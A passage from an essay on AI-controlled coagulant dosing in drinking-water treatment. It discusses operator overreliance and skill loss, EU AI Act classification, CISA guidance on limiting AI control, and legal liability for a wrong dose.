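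Accidents in the process industries show how people come to depend on automatic protection. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, causing a huge explosion. *Buncefield: Why Did It Happen?* (2011), by British safety regulators, explains that the tank's level gauge had stuck and that a separate switch meant to stop the filling failed. Staff had come to rely on alarms to control the filling. The accident is stronger evidence of overreliance than of lost skill, and it shows why an independent shut-off needs regular testing.

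Wu and colleagues describe a method from the nuclear industry for estimating how often people make mistakes. The method multiplies the normal error rate for a task by a factor for each unfavourable condition, such as inexperience, time pressure or poor feedback. In their example, five such conditions raise the chance of an error from 0.2% to about 4%. The figures are illustrative, but an operator who suddenly has to take over from a model in a storm could face several of these conditions at once.

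The usual reply is that drills and simulators can keep operators competent. Bainbridge herself suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. Evidence from aviation partly supports this. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact even when they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

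If water operators are similar, working out what has gone wrong will matter more in a drill than pressing the right buttons. For example, an operator could replay a past storm in which one turbidity meter is misleading, and have to find the faulty reading before choosing a dose. Running the real plant manually on calm days is useful but gives no practice with storms, and a simulator can reproduce only faults that somebody has thought of. Drills therefore reduce the loss of skill but do not eliminate it, and they take up some of the staff time that automation was supposed to save.

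### The risk of keeping weak manual control

These conditions could delay a useful system for years, and the existing manual control may be as poor as it was at Walkerton or Jackson. If an operator revises the coagulant dose once a day and a storm begins at a random time, the next revision comes 12 hours later on average, whereas K-water's software repeats its analysis every few minutes.

A utility should therefore compare a learned system with how its staff actually run the plant, including at night and during holidays. A model that sometimes sets a bad dose may still be safer than an exhausted operator who often adjusts the dose late. This argument is strongest for small utilities that cannot afford a coagulation expert.

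But a utility with weak manual control has established alternatives to a learned system, such as a chlorine analyser with an alarm, flow-paced dosing and automatic filter shut-offs. CISA advises utilities to consider whether established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. At a neglected plant, these devices should come first, because they are easier to test and a learned system would need most of them anyway. The utility can run a model in advisory mode while it installs them.

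### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water. Providers of these systems must meet requirements for risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include those at municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

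It is less clear whether a dosing model counts as a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) say that such a component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and they exclude systems that only improve efficiency or cost. This test suits a bridge better than a water plant, because a wrong coagulant dose can make thousands of people ill without damaging the plant.

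The July regulation is broader because it includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, though it also excludes systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance. Under that wording, a closed-loop coagulant model at a plant with *Cryptosporidium* in its source water would probably be high-risk, even if the vendor sold it as a way to save chemicals.

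The utility could argue that its independent shut-offs would contain any failure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, gives this some support by excluding a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of the tool. A well-protected plant might therefore fall outside the rules, which would be reasonable only if somebody regularly tested the shut-offs.

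The European Commission gives few examples for water. It counts AI pressure sensors in water networks as safety components, along with systems that predict sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Its examples for electricity are hard to reconcile. It classifies a system that detects anomalies to support operators' decisions as high-risk, but not one that detects anomalies for an operator to check. A utility planning to use anomaly detection would struggle to tell which example applied.

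The law firm McCann FitzGerald writes in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the draft guidelines also limit the high-risk category to operators that a government has designated as "critical entities". If this reading is right, a model classed as high-risk in a large city could be unregulated in a village. That would be a serious gap, because small supplies account for many outbreaks.

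Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whether or not the system is high-risk. Under the July regulation, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies and the water industry

Voluntary guidance led by CISA and Australia's cybersecurity agency addresses the practical problems of running a plant more directly than the AI Act does. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It also says operators should decide in advance when a plant will return to conventional or manual control. According to CISA, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

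The nine agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment. None of the agencies is South Korean, although South Korea has gone furthest with closed-loop dosing.

The CISA guidance treats cybersecurity as part of safety. A model that needs a permanent connection to a vendor's servers gives attackers another way into the plant. CISA therefore prefers that the plant send data out without giving the AI system lasting access to the control network. This is easy with an advisory model because an operator can enter its recommendations by hand. A closed-loop model has to send commands to the pump, so running it on a computer inside the plant is safer.

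Requirements from drinking water regulators that specifically address learned dosing are hard to find. The American Water Works Association's 2026 survey reported utilities' opinions of AI but set no standard. Existing drinking water rules, such as Ontario's rule on logging the chlorine residual, still apply when software chooses the dose.

### Who answers for a wrong dose

The utility should be legally responsible for a wrong dose, even if a vendor's software chose it. South West Water was convicted of supplying unfit water after the Brixham outbreak, and a utility whose model underdosed coagulant would also be the supplier. The Walkerton Inquiry explains that Ontario generally placed legal duties on the municipality that owned a system, partly because the municipality could raise money for improvements and the company operating the system might change. The second reason also applies to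 software vendors, which may change even more often.

The utility can still hold the vendor to account through its contract. CISA recommends requiring vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give bad advice, and letting the operator switch AI features off. The EU AI Act normally treats the vendor as the system's provider and the utility as its deployer, or user. But a utility that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. The original vendor must then tell the utility about known limitations and ways the system can fail, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Before its staff retrain a model, a utility should therefore find out whether doing so would make it legally responsible for the design.

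Individual operators should answer for decisions they had the knowledge and authority to make. It would be fair to blame an operator for silencing a filter alarm without checking the filter, but much less fair to blame one for accepting a plausible dose from a model that nobody had trained them to question. O'Connor similarly refused to put all the blame for Walkerton on Stan Koebel.

The person with authority to stop the supply needs protection from managers worried about the company's reputation, a concern that appears to have influenced Sydney's narrower warning. Wu and colleagues note that frequent warnings can damage a water company's reputation, and that companies should ideally coordinate such decisions with health authorities. The named person therefore needs to be able to contact health officials directly, and needs written authority to act without waiting for senior managers to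 agree. A deputy with the same authority must be available whenever that person is off duty.
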